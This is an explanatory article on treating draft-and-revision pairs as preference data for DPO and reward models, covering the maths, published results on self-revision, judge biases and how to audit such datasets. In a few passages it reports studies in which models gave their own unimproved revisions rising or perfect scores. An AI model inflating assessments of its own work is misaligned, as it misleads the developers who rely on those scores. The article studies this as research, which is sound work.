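# What models learn from before-and-after revision pairs treated as preferences

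## How a draft and its revision become a preference pair

A preference pair is a piece of training data for a language model, made up of a prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". After a model has learned to predict text in general, developers train it on many such pairs so that it becomes more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones than answers like the rejected ones.

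In the standard procedure, a person reads both answers and picks one. For some datasets, a person or another model (the reviser) instead edits an existing answer (the draft), and the edited version (the revision) is recorded as the winner. The two texts form a revision pair. Nobody has compared them, so the label is right only if the edit improved the draft.

### From a choice to a training signal

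The simplest way to use a good answer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce it. SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. This makes each next word of the good answer a little more probable. SFT needs only one answer per prompt, but it gives the model no information about which answers would be worse. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a recent language model, argues that open-ended writing requests rarely have a single best answer, so it makes sense to teach the model that some answers are better than others, as well as giving it one to imitate.

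To learn from pairs, a developer needs a rule that connects labels to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparison and dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on this rule. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, it reads

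$$P(\text{answer 1 wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The better answer usually wins, and wins more often the better it is. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of three points 95%, so the model expects the worse answer to win now and then.

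A reward model is a network that learns from labelled pairs to score text, as a stand-in for the person who chose. Training makes the recorded choices probable under the model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen text and $y_l$ the rejected text. In the older pipeline, a second stage then trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

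Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of that second stage, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from the end of SFT. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Write $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how many times as probable an answer is under some model $\pi$ as under the reference model. For any reward function the best achievable model has a known form, the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward:

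$$\rho(y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the language model directly:

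$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs, where $\rho$ now belongs to the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. In words, DPO makes the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, the difference between the scores that the model in training implicitly gives the two texts. Training normally begins with the model identical to the reference, so every margin starts at zero and every pair contributes the same loss, $\log 2$. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round then pull hardest on its parameters.

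The value of $\beta$ determines how far the model must move to reach a given margin. At 0.1, the setting in the *Index SLM Technical Report* and several other works discussed below, a margin of 1 means that the odds of the chosen text against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The change per word can still be small, because the probability of a text is a product over all its words, and a gain of roughly 10% on each of a hundred words is enough to produce that factor.

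The loss takes in a prompt, a winner and a loser. How the winner came by its label appears nowhere in the formula.

### Two ways to arrive at a label

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model writes this draft: "Boil the egg for about ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Ten minutes gives a hard yolk.

One way to get a preference pair is to sample the model again. This time it writes, "Six or seven minutes, starting from boiling water." A person sees both answers in random order and says which is better. This is an independent comparison, meaning that the two texts were produced separately and nobody fixed the outcome beforehand. Most people would choose the new answer. Someone who liked the tip about cold water, or who has never timed an egg, might choose the draft, so the draft would win a few of many such comparisons.

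Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, state the process formally. A prompt comes from a distribution $\mu$, the model $\pi$ produces two answers independently, and a label then falls at random, with a probability $p^*$ that depends on the two answers:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \, y_1 \text{ wins}) = \mu(x)\, \pi(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi(y_2 \mid x)\, p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

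They argue that more data will settle what prompts and answers look like, but that uncertainty about the last factor will persist. People, in their view, remain subjective and inconsistent, and the same annotator may judge differently on another day.

The other way is to hand the draft to a reviser and ask for something better. The reviser changes one word: "Boil the egg for about six minutes, then cool it in cold water." The dataset stores the six-minute text as chosen and the ten-minute text as rejected. In the same notation the process becomes

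$$P(x, y, y') = \mu(x)\, \pi(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y), \qquad \text{with } y' \text{ always the winner.}$$

Here $q$ describes how the reviser turns a draft $y$ into a revision $y'$, in notation from *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026). Unlike in the first formula, the second text depends on the first, and there is no random label. Misra and colleagues stress that only one of the two texts comes from the reference model, whereas the usual theory assumes that both do, and that this affects both the mathematics and the results in practice.

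In the egg example, asking a judge and assuming the revision is better both produce the correct label. They can produce different labels when the revision is poor. Suppose the reviser had kept the ten-minute cooking time and added a cheerful opening sentence about breakfast. A judge could have noticed that the yolk would still be hard and called it a tie, or preferred the shorter draft, but assuming the revision is better would still have labeled it the winner.

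Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) draw the same contrast in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*. In ordinary preference data, two texts exist and a preference follows from them: $s_1 \rightarrow (s_1 \succ s_2) \leftarrow s_2$. In editing, the preference comes first and, together with the draft $s_2$, produces the new text $s_1$: $(s_1 \succ s_2) \rightarrow s_1 \leftarrow s_2$. They see this as an advantage and call the resulting preferences reliable by construction, because editors create the new text knowing that it should be better.

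Berger and colleagues' argument is strongest for translation, their own field. One translation can be more fluent and another more faithful, or better on formality or terminology, and annotators who must choose between two plausible ones struggle to weigh these qualities. Berger and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer and others in which raters agreed less when ranking pairs of translations than when scoring each out of five. An editor avoids the problem by fixing what is wrong. Still, "should be better" describes the editor's intent, which makes it clear which version to label as preferred but doesn't establish how often the revision is actually better.

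Preference pairs can also be made in ways other than independent comparison and revision. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts, so differences between the datasets don't come from the prompts. Two contain judged pairs, where a person, model or reward model has compared the texts. Another contains source-labelled pairs, where the label depends only on who wrote each text.

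| Dataset | Rejected text | Chosen text | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision pairs | An answer from the model in training | A stronger model's edit of that answer | A rule: the revision wins |
| Judged pairs, own answers | One of two answers from the model in training | The other answer | A judge model's comparison |
| Judged pairs, others' answers | One of two answers from other models | The other answer | A judge model's comparison |
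| Source-labelled pairs | An answer from the model in training | A stronger model's fresh answer | A rule: the stronger model wins |

The source-labelled set is a useful control because, like the revision pairs, it has a fixed label and a stronger author, but the two texts in each pair don't share wording.

### Where revision pairs come from

Translation agencies produce revision pairs as a by-product. A translator corrects a machine translation, and the agency publishes the corrected version, called a post-edit. Usually the agency discards the raw machine output or trains on the post-edit alone by SFT. Berger and colleagues argue that this wastes half the information, since a post-edit also shows what was wrong with the draft. They took their data from public competitions in automatic post-editing, with 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from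 the localisation of Microsoft Office. The drafts came from other translation systems rather than Tower-Base, the model they trained, so the pairs recorded those systems' errors.

Translators left 448 of the German drafts (about 6%) and 5,263 of the Russian drafts (about 57%) unchanged. An unchanged draft is identical to its revision, so more than half of the Russian collection provided no preferences, even though a professional had read every sentence and presumably found most of them good enough.

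Writing assistants generate the same kind of record when people correct an email or a summary before using it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, point out that such edits cost the developer nothing, whereas rankings require paid annotators. Their system uses a language model to infer from the edits what the user likes (bullet points, say) and adds that description to later prompts, rather than turning the edits into pairs. Misra and colleagues adapted the same two tasks, summaries and emails, and built pairs, reasoning that a user who changes one text into another must prefer the result. The same log can also supply SFT targets, or a penalty equal to the amount of editing. They argue for pairs because a user may fix only part of a bad answer. Imitating the edited text could then teach the model to write answers that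 are only partly fixed, while the direction of the change would still be informative.

Both studies used simulated users. When Gao and colleagues simulated theirs by asking GPT-4 outright to edit an answer, it always made changes, even if the answer already satisfied the user's stated taste. They had to add a step in which GPT-4 first decided whether the answer needed editing. Without a step like that, an automatic reviser makes every draft the rejected answer in its preference pair, however good the draft was.

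AI revision under written principles goes back to Anthropic's work on harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The method used both revisions and preference pairs, but it did not use the revisions as preferred texts or the drafts as rejected ones. In the first of its two stages, a helpful but unguarded model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer in light of a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote it. It went through four rounds of criticism and revision for each of 182,831 prompts. The researchers then trained a model on the revisions by plain SFT, mixing in ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful.

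Only the second stage used preference pairs. The newly trained model produced two answers to each prompt, and a separate model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These were independent comparisons, with an AI as the judge. Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities as training targets, so if the judge gave an answer a 60% chance of being better, the target was 60%. In the version where the judge answered without first reasoning step by step, these graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. A revision pair has no judge to provide a probability, so its label is 1.

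By 2024 researchers were using the same idea to make preference data, with the revision as one side of a pair rather than as an SFT target. In *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report*, Lambert and colleagues (2024) had three models (DBRX, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) hold planned conversations with themselves. They borrowed principles from Constitutional AI and similar work, and created synthetic preference data by revising the last turn of the conversation.

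*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, from the same year (2024), describes how Meta combined human edits with human judgments. Annotators compared answers from two different models and graded their preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For some prompts they then improved the preferred answer, either by rewriting it themselves or by giving the model feedback and letting it try again. Meta stored the result as the ranking edited > chosen > rejected. Annotators had directly compared the chosen and rejected answers, but the edited answer ranked above the chosen one only because it had been edited. The reward model was trained on both kinds of ranking, with the two or three answers to a prompt shuffled into a single training example. Meta also discarded pairs whose answers the annotators had graded as similar, but they gave those grades before any editing.

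A stronger model can also do the revising. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, and had GPT-4 Turbo improve their clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible. In their example, the revision keeps the outline of an answer about restaurants but corrects the number of restaurants in Paris from two to three. They wanted the two texts to differ in little besides the improvement, and they trained their best-performing model on these pairs with a modified training objective. They remark that Meta's human edits seem to have aimed for a larger gap in quality.

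Misra and colleagues published research on revision pairs in January 2026, and two training reports from later that year describe other ways to build preference pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers per prompt, scoring them with a separate model, and, for most of the data, pairing the highest scorer with the lowest. The developers dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning length instead of quality. The *Index SLM Technical Report* also describes scoring sampled answers for writing tasks, using the developers' own reward model, but for safety data the developers decided in advance which answer would be chosen. They first tried pairing human-written refusals with the model's own replies to dangerous requests. They later used a system prompt to make the same model refuse,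 and labelled that refusal as chosen. As with a revision, the label is set in advance, but the refusal is written from scratch instead of edited from the rejected reply.

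## How often the revision is better than the draft

Finding out how often revisions improve on their drafts requires comparing the two texts, and each comparison has four possible outcomes. In the egg example, changing ten minutes to six makes the answer better, changing "about ten minutes" to "roughly ten minutes" leaves it equivalent, and changing ten to fifteen makes it worse. Correcting the time but deleting the tip about cold water makes the answer better on one criterion and worse on another, so which version is better overall depends on how the judge weighs the two.

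Most of the published evidence comes from scoring drafts and revisions against an answer key. This method clearly separates wins, losses and ties, but it misses revisions that are better in some ways and worse in others, as well as any difference between two correct answers.

### Models revising without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and they suspect that a request to reconsider pushes the model towards one of them.

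Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tasks, which Huang and colleagues traced to the stopping rule. The experimenters had checked the answer key after each round and stopped once the answer was right, so revision could never make a correct draft wrong. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with that rule but fell to 74.7% without it.

A revision can score higher than its draft because the draft was written from worse instructions. "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports an example from a task that asks for a text containing a long list of given concepts. In the original experiment, revision raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the instructions for revising explained the task more fully than the instructions for drafting. With a clearer first prompt, the drafts scored 81.8%, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1%.

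Having a model score its own draft and revision, and keep the revision only if it scores higher, may not filter out bad revisions. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this procedure for ten rounds, partly on translations into English from Yoruba and three other languages with little training data. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations higher and higher scores, while an automatic metric that compares translations with a human reference stayed flat. One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's draft said that rats without diabetes had developed it. The second revision made the same mistake in smoother words, but GPT-4 raised the translation's score from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11. A graduate student who scored 50 examples from before and after the ten rounds found no measurable improvement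 in any of three models. The revisions did become more fluent, so a judge who couldn't read Yoruba might well have preferred them.

Those models are now old, and results from 2026 are more varied. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and on causal reasoning (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found gains on every benchmark when they pooled five models, but they had picked the tasks because a second look seemed likely to help. One task was SAT, finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, where a solution is easier to check than to find.

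Both papers report how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Those counts show what would happen if a developer turned every draft and revision into a preference pair. Below, a win means only the revision was correct, and a tie means the draft and revision were both right or both wrong.

| Model and task | Win | Tie | Loss | Wins among decided pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
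| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5% | 65.4% | 2.1% | 94% | Stav and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 28.9% | 67.8% | 3.3% | 90% | Zhang |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 9.9% | 86.8% | 3.3% | 75% | Zhang |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 10.6% | 80.1% | 9.3% | 53% | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% | 49% | Stav and colleagues |
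| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 3.7% | 91.4% | 4.9% | 43% | Zhang |

Ties are the most common result in every row. Many are pairs of wrong answers. In the Llama-3.1-8B row, the draft and the revision were both wrong on 708 of the 1,319 problems. Labelling the revision as chosen in those pairs is harmless only if it is the better of the two wrong answers, which can't be determined from the answer key.

The bottom row looks odd, because Llama-3.1-70B is a competent reviser. It repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. The trouble is that it had far more right answers to spoil. If $a$ is the share of drafts that are right, $R$ the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right drafts that it ruins, Zhang writes the change in accuracy as

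$$\Delta = (1-a)R - aH.$$

This is positive only while $a < R/(R+H)$. For Llama-3.1-70B the threshold is about 87%, and 89% of its drafts were right. So a developer who improves the drafting model but keeps the same revision procedure can end up with a larger share of wrong labels.

The wording of the revision request also affects how good the revision is. Zhang asked 11 models to revise the same BoolQ answers, using five different requests. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and wording that pressed the model to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Stav and colleagues saw a similar drop in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models did better after revising, so the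 drop may be specific to that model and task.

Answer keys are of little use for grading essays and legal analysis, which are closer to what people ask of chat models. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists of about ten yes/no items for each of 1,000 problems, including humanities essays and bar exam questions, with GPT-4.1 judging whether an answer meets each item. When 34 models revised their answers over several turns with no guidance, the share of answers that met every item changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. A small net change can hide many changes in both directions. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third versions, 19.1% of the verdicts went from correct to incorrect and 8.1% went from incorrect to correct.

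Self-revision has appeared to work much better where quality is a matter of taste. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints the 2023 results of Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output. With GPT-4, the score for rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment rose from 3.8 to 36.2, while the score for maths rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. However, the warning about unequal prompts came from this same line of work.

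### Revising with feedback or a check

Models revise better when they are told what is wrong with the draft. When Lee and colleagues listed the checklist items that an answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from meeting the full checklist on 18.7% of problems to 98.4% after five turns. Smaller models gained less, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 75.8% when given the complete checklist without instructions on how to satisfy it. When told about only half of their failures, the models fixed that half and mostly left the rest. Their main difficulty seems to be finding faults, since they can usually fix the ones that are pointed out.

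These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the same checklist supplied both the feedback and the grade. A revision that met all ten items would score higher even if it became bloated or dull. Models can also fail to act on good feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models kept their wrong answers despite targeted criticism from a source that had the right ones.

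Automatic checks can also accept edits that don't fix the fault. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that repairs faults in AI-written papers and accepts an edit only if it passes certain tests. In one experiment, the researchers planted a stray number in 24 documents. The system accepted all 24 edits, but only 16 removed the fault. In another case, the model replaced a made-up citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim. The check tested only whether the reference existed.

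Revision is most dependable when the draft has a definite fault, someone other than the reviser has identified it, and a small edit can fix it. Stav and colleagues found that self-revision helped more on the kinds of reasoning question that other models rated as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Requests such as "make this clearer and more engaging" meet none of these conditions, yet they are common in making preference data. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, received much the same request when it produced the revision pairs of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

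Mixed results should also be most common in open-ended revision. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had models revise essays written by people. The researchers gave the models experts' comments on each draft, partly because AI revision tends to make essays more alike and these comments reduce that tendency. A judge who reads one pair at a time can't see this effect, so each revision might be better than its draft while the collection gets duller.

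Human editors have an advantage over many automatic revisers because they can choose to leave a text alone, as the translators in Berger and colleagues' Russian data did more than half the time. But their edits can go out of date when a newer system writes better drafts than the system whose drafts they corrected. People are also poor judges of whether their own edits helped.

### Why a bad revision is hard to notice

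Garcia-Rada, John, O'Brien and Norton studied this last problem in a Harvard working paper, *The revision bias* (2019). According to the abstract, which Lewis (2019) reprinted in *Department of duh*, a column on new research, the more MBA students had changed their résumés, the more highly they thought of the revisions. Observers who then read the résumés with the labels swapped rated the originals, which they believed were revisions, above the actual revisions. The label affected their ratings more than any improvement the students had made. A dataset builder would want to know how often readers prefer the revised résumé when they don't know which is which, but the experiment doesn't give that figure.

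In the other experiments, the newer option was no better. *Latest Isn't Always Greatest* (Blanding, 2022) describes one in which shoppers chose between selfie sticks that extended to 24 and 16 inches. Only 15% took the shorter stick, but about 31% did when the researchers labelled it "newer" and changed nothing else. In another experiment, people enjoyed a video game more and reported fewer bugs when it was labelled "version 5" than others did when the identical game was labelled "version 2". *Consumer Mere Newness Bias* (Jie and Li) reports a similar preference for newer products of identical quality, which extended even to rolls of a die.

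*A Preference for Revision Absent Objective Improvement*, an expanded version of the working paper, suggests that people prefer revisions because they believe revisers intend to improve things and assume too readily that they succeeded. Treating revision pairs as preferences relies on very similar reasoning. The effect weakened when the researchers gave people reason to distrust the reviser. The studies used items such as sweets and selfie sticks rather than paragraphs of model output, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but labelling a draft "before" and its revision "after" clearly risks biasing annotators toward the revision.

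It is less clear whether model judges have the same bias. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built CALM, a test suite that alters one feature of a judge's input and checks whether the verdict changes. To test for what they call refinement-aware bias, they had six models score improved answers to open-ended questions, once with only the improved answer and once with its revision history as well.

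| Judge | Average score, revision alone | Average score, with history |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 |
| Claude-3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 |

Four judges gave higher scores when shown the history and two gave lower ones. The largest change was a drop, and the six changes almost cancel out. Ye and colleagues write in their discussion that the judge "consistently scored refined answers higher", which is hard to reconcile with these averages. The history includes the original answer as well as the fact that it was refined, so a higher score might only reflect the contrast with a weaker text. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reused CALM for nine other biases but not this one. The evidence supports hiding the history from a judge, because seeing it can change scores, but doesn't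 support a general claim that model judges favour revised text.

Other biases of model judges have firmer support. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists biases related to an answer's position, its length, and whether it comes from the judge's own model family. Length matters especially here, because a judge biased toward long answers will favor revisions that pad the draft. *XtraGPT* (2025), a project on revising academic papers, reports length-adjusted win rates for this reason.

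Whether a revision is rated better than the draft can also depend on which model judges it. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models review 504 conference papers and versions of them rewritten in more confident language. Two models scored the confident versions higher, two scored the originals higher, and two showed no significant difference.

Selecting low-scoring drafts can also create an apparent improvement. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave papers higher scores after revision, but among the human-written papers, the researchers revised only those that all three reviewers had scored below 6. Some papers in such a group will have scored low by chance, and would score higher on a second reading even without revision. Scoring the unchanged drafts again would show how much of the gain came from chance.

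A model might also err in the other direction by rejecting a good edit to its own draft. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as "use only capital letters". They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with one small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family did so in a new one. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the study found no sign that models are more likely to reject good fixes to their own drafts.

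The fresh models varied greatly in strictness, which makes the comparison less clear, and the study covered only mid-tier models and simple instructions. The more useful result for anyone planning an audit may be that both groups rejected between a seventh and a fifth of the edits that a program had certified as improvements. Some of those rejections were reasonable. One author objected that an edit added the required name to a limerick but broke its rhyme scheme, a mixed result that the program had recorded as a plain improvement.

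### Auditing a set of revision pairs

An auditor starts with a random sample of pairs from the finished dataset and removes anything that gives away which text is the revision, including version labels, tracked changes and openings such as "Here is an improved version". A judge then reads the prompt and compares the two texts, which are shown in random order. If the judge is a model, the auditor should run it on each pair in both orders and count the pair as undecided if the verdict changes.

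The judge should not be the model that wrote the revision, or one closely related to it, given how Xu and colleagues' models scored their own revisions. Ye and colleagues also advise against using one model to both write and judge. For specialised material, the judge needs enough knowledge to spot the error, as the Yoruba example shows.

The form should allow "no real difference", because judges who are forced to choose will pick at random when they see none, and some versions of the Bradley–Terry model can use ties directly. Separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and style, alongside the overall verdict, will show when a revision is better in one respect and worse in another. Including some pairs with a known answer, such as a draft with a planted error, helps measure how often the judge is wrong. Source-labelled data needs the same checks. When others re-judged the widely used Orca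 pairs, they found ties and reversed labels.

Suppose an auditor samples 200 pairs, each from a different prompt, and the revision wins 140. The observed win rate is 70%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about $0.70 \pm 1.96 \times 0.032$, or 64% to 76%. What this means for the labels depends on the other 60 pairs. The table works out two possibilities, with 95% intervals in brackets.

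| | 60 losses, no ties | 20 losses, 40 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Wins among all pairs | 70% (64–76%) | 70% (64–76%) |
| Losses among all pairs | 30% (24–36%) | 10% (6–14%) |
| Wins among decided pairs | 70% (64–76%) | 87.5% (82–93%) |

An audit that reports only "70% wins" doesn't show whether the judge preferred the draft in the remaining pairs or saw no difference. If there are few ties, almost a third of the labels are reversed. If a fifth of the pairs are ties, only a tenth of the labels are reversed, but the tied pairs are still labeled as preferences.

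The intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the judge is always right. If there are no ties and the judge picks the worse text with probability $e$, an observed win rate $p$ corresponds to a true rate of $(p-e)/(1-2e)$. With $p = 0.70$ and $e = 0.15$, the true rate would be about 79%. The formula doesn't correct the errors of a judge biased toward long answers, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions.

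Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 900 pairs. A larger sample would also help because the average can hide differences between kinds of task. If the 200 pairs are split evenly among four kinds, each has only 50, and a 70% win rate on one kind is uncertain by about 13 points in each direction. That is too imprecise to distinguish a task where revision usually helps from one where it does little better than chance.

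## What training learns when the revision always wins

When the revision always wins, anyone who knows which text is the revision can fill in the "chosen" column without reading either text. The labels therefore add no information beyond the texts' origins. They can't show how often the revision is better, though an audit can estimate this. If a judge compares the texts and prefers the revision in 70% of pairs, the origins alone no longer determine the label, and each verdict adds about 0.88 bits of information on average, close to the one bit of a fair coin toss.

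A model trained on these pairs therefore learns only from the new text and how it differs from a typical draft. In the egg example, the useful part is the word "six". But the reviser also wrote the rest of the revision, including any habits of phrasing, and the label applies equally to all of it.

### The best score is a ratio of probabilities

For a fixed prompt, let $d(y)$ be the probability that the draft is text $y$, and $v(y)$ the probability that the revision is text $y$. Suppose for now that the draft and the revision are drawn independently from these distributions, as if the reviser never looked at the draft.

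Someone strips the labels from a pair and shows us two texts, $a$ and $b$. Either $a$ is the revision and $b$ the draft, which has probability $v(a)\,d(b)$, or the reverse, which has probability $v(b)\,d(a)$. So

$$P(a \text{ is the revision}) = \frac{v(a)\,d(b)}{v(a)\,d(b) + v(b)\,d(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{v(a)}{d(a)} - \log\frac{v(b)}{d(b)}\right).$$

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score

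$$s(y) = \log\frac{v(y)}{d(y)}.$$

Because the revision always wins, the chance that $a$ is the revision is also the chance that $a$ wins. The loss $-\log\sigma$ is lowest on average when the predicted chances match the true ones, so a reward model with unlimited data and capacity would learn this score, up to an added constant. The score is positive for texts that are more common among revisions than among drafts, and quality affects it only through the reviser's behaviour.

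In DPO, $\beta\log\rho(y)$ takes the place of the score. Setting it equal to $s(y)$ plus a constant and solving for the model gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{v(y)}{d(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove this result without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also show that reinforcement learning would reach the same model if the reward were $\log(v/d)$ and $\beta$ were the weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With revision pairs, the reward comes from the reviser's habits, whereas in the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues it came from people's choices.

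Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, tested a closely related prediction using numbered categories in place of texts, so no item was better than another. They drew every chosen item from the reference distribution and every rejected item from another distribution, and picked the two so that their theory predicted which distribution training would produce. DPO converged on the predicted distribution, and did so better than four other training objectives. The theory assumes enough data to cover every possible text, which is easy with numbered categories but impossible with paragraphs.

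When the drafts come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, $d$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the formula reduces to $v$. The ideal model then writes just as the reviser does, which is also the goal of SFT on the revisions. Pan and colleagues found a similar connection between DPO and SFT when the chosen texts stay fixed and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. In that setup, the DPO gradient is approximately the SFT gradient plus a term that keeps the model near the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model both ways and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general conversation, with a correction for length. The model scored 12.7 before either kind of training. On one set of prompts, it scored 37.6 after DPO and 35.8 after SFT, and on another, 19.0 after DPO and 18.7 after SFT.

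They also varied the quality of the two sides separately. With the best available answer as the chosen text, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected text changed from the worst answer to a good one. With the worst answer as the rejected text, improving the chosen one raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. The pairs were separate answers graded by a reward model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about edits, but it fits the view that most of the useful signal for DPO is in the chosen text.

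### How a reviser's habit grows

British spelling makes no difference to a text's quality. Suppose 20% of drafts use it and 40% of revisions do, because the reviser happens to write that way, and drafts and revisions are otherwise alike. A text with British spelling has the ratio $0.4/0.2 = 2$, and a text without it has $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. The first ratio is $8/3$ times the second.

Counting pairs gives the same figure. If drafts and revisions are independent, 32% of pairs have British spelling only in the revision ($0.8 \times 0.4$), and 12% have it only in the draft ($0.2 \times 0.6$). British spelling therefore wins 73% of the pairs in which the spelling differs, which matches $\sigma(\log(8/3))$.

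If the drafts come from the reference model, the odds of British spelling start at 1 to 4, and the ideal DPO model multiplies them by $(8/3)^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds of British spelling after training | Share of answers with British spelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 4,546 | 99.98% |

The bottom row is closest to normal practice, since Pan and colleagues report that developers commonly set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At these values, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is so weak that the ideal model goes far beyond anything the reviser did.

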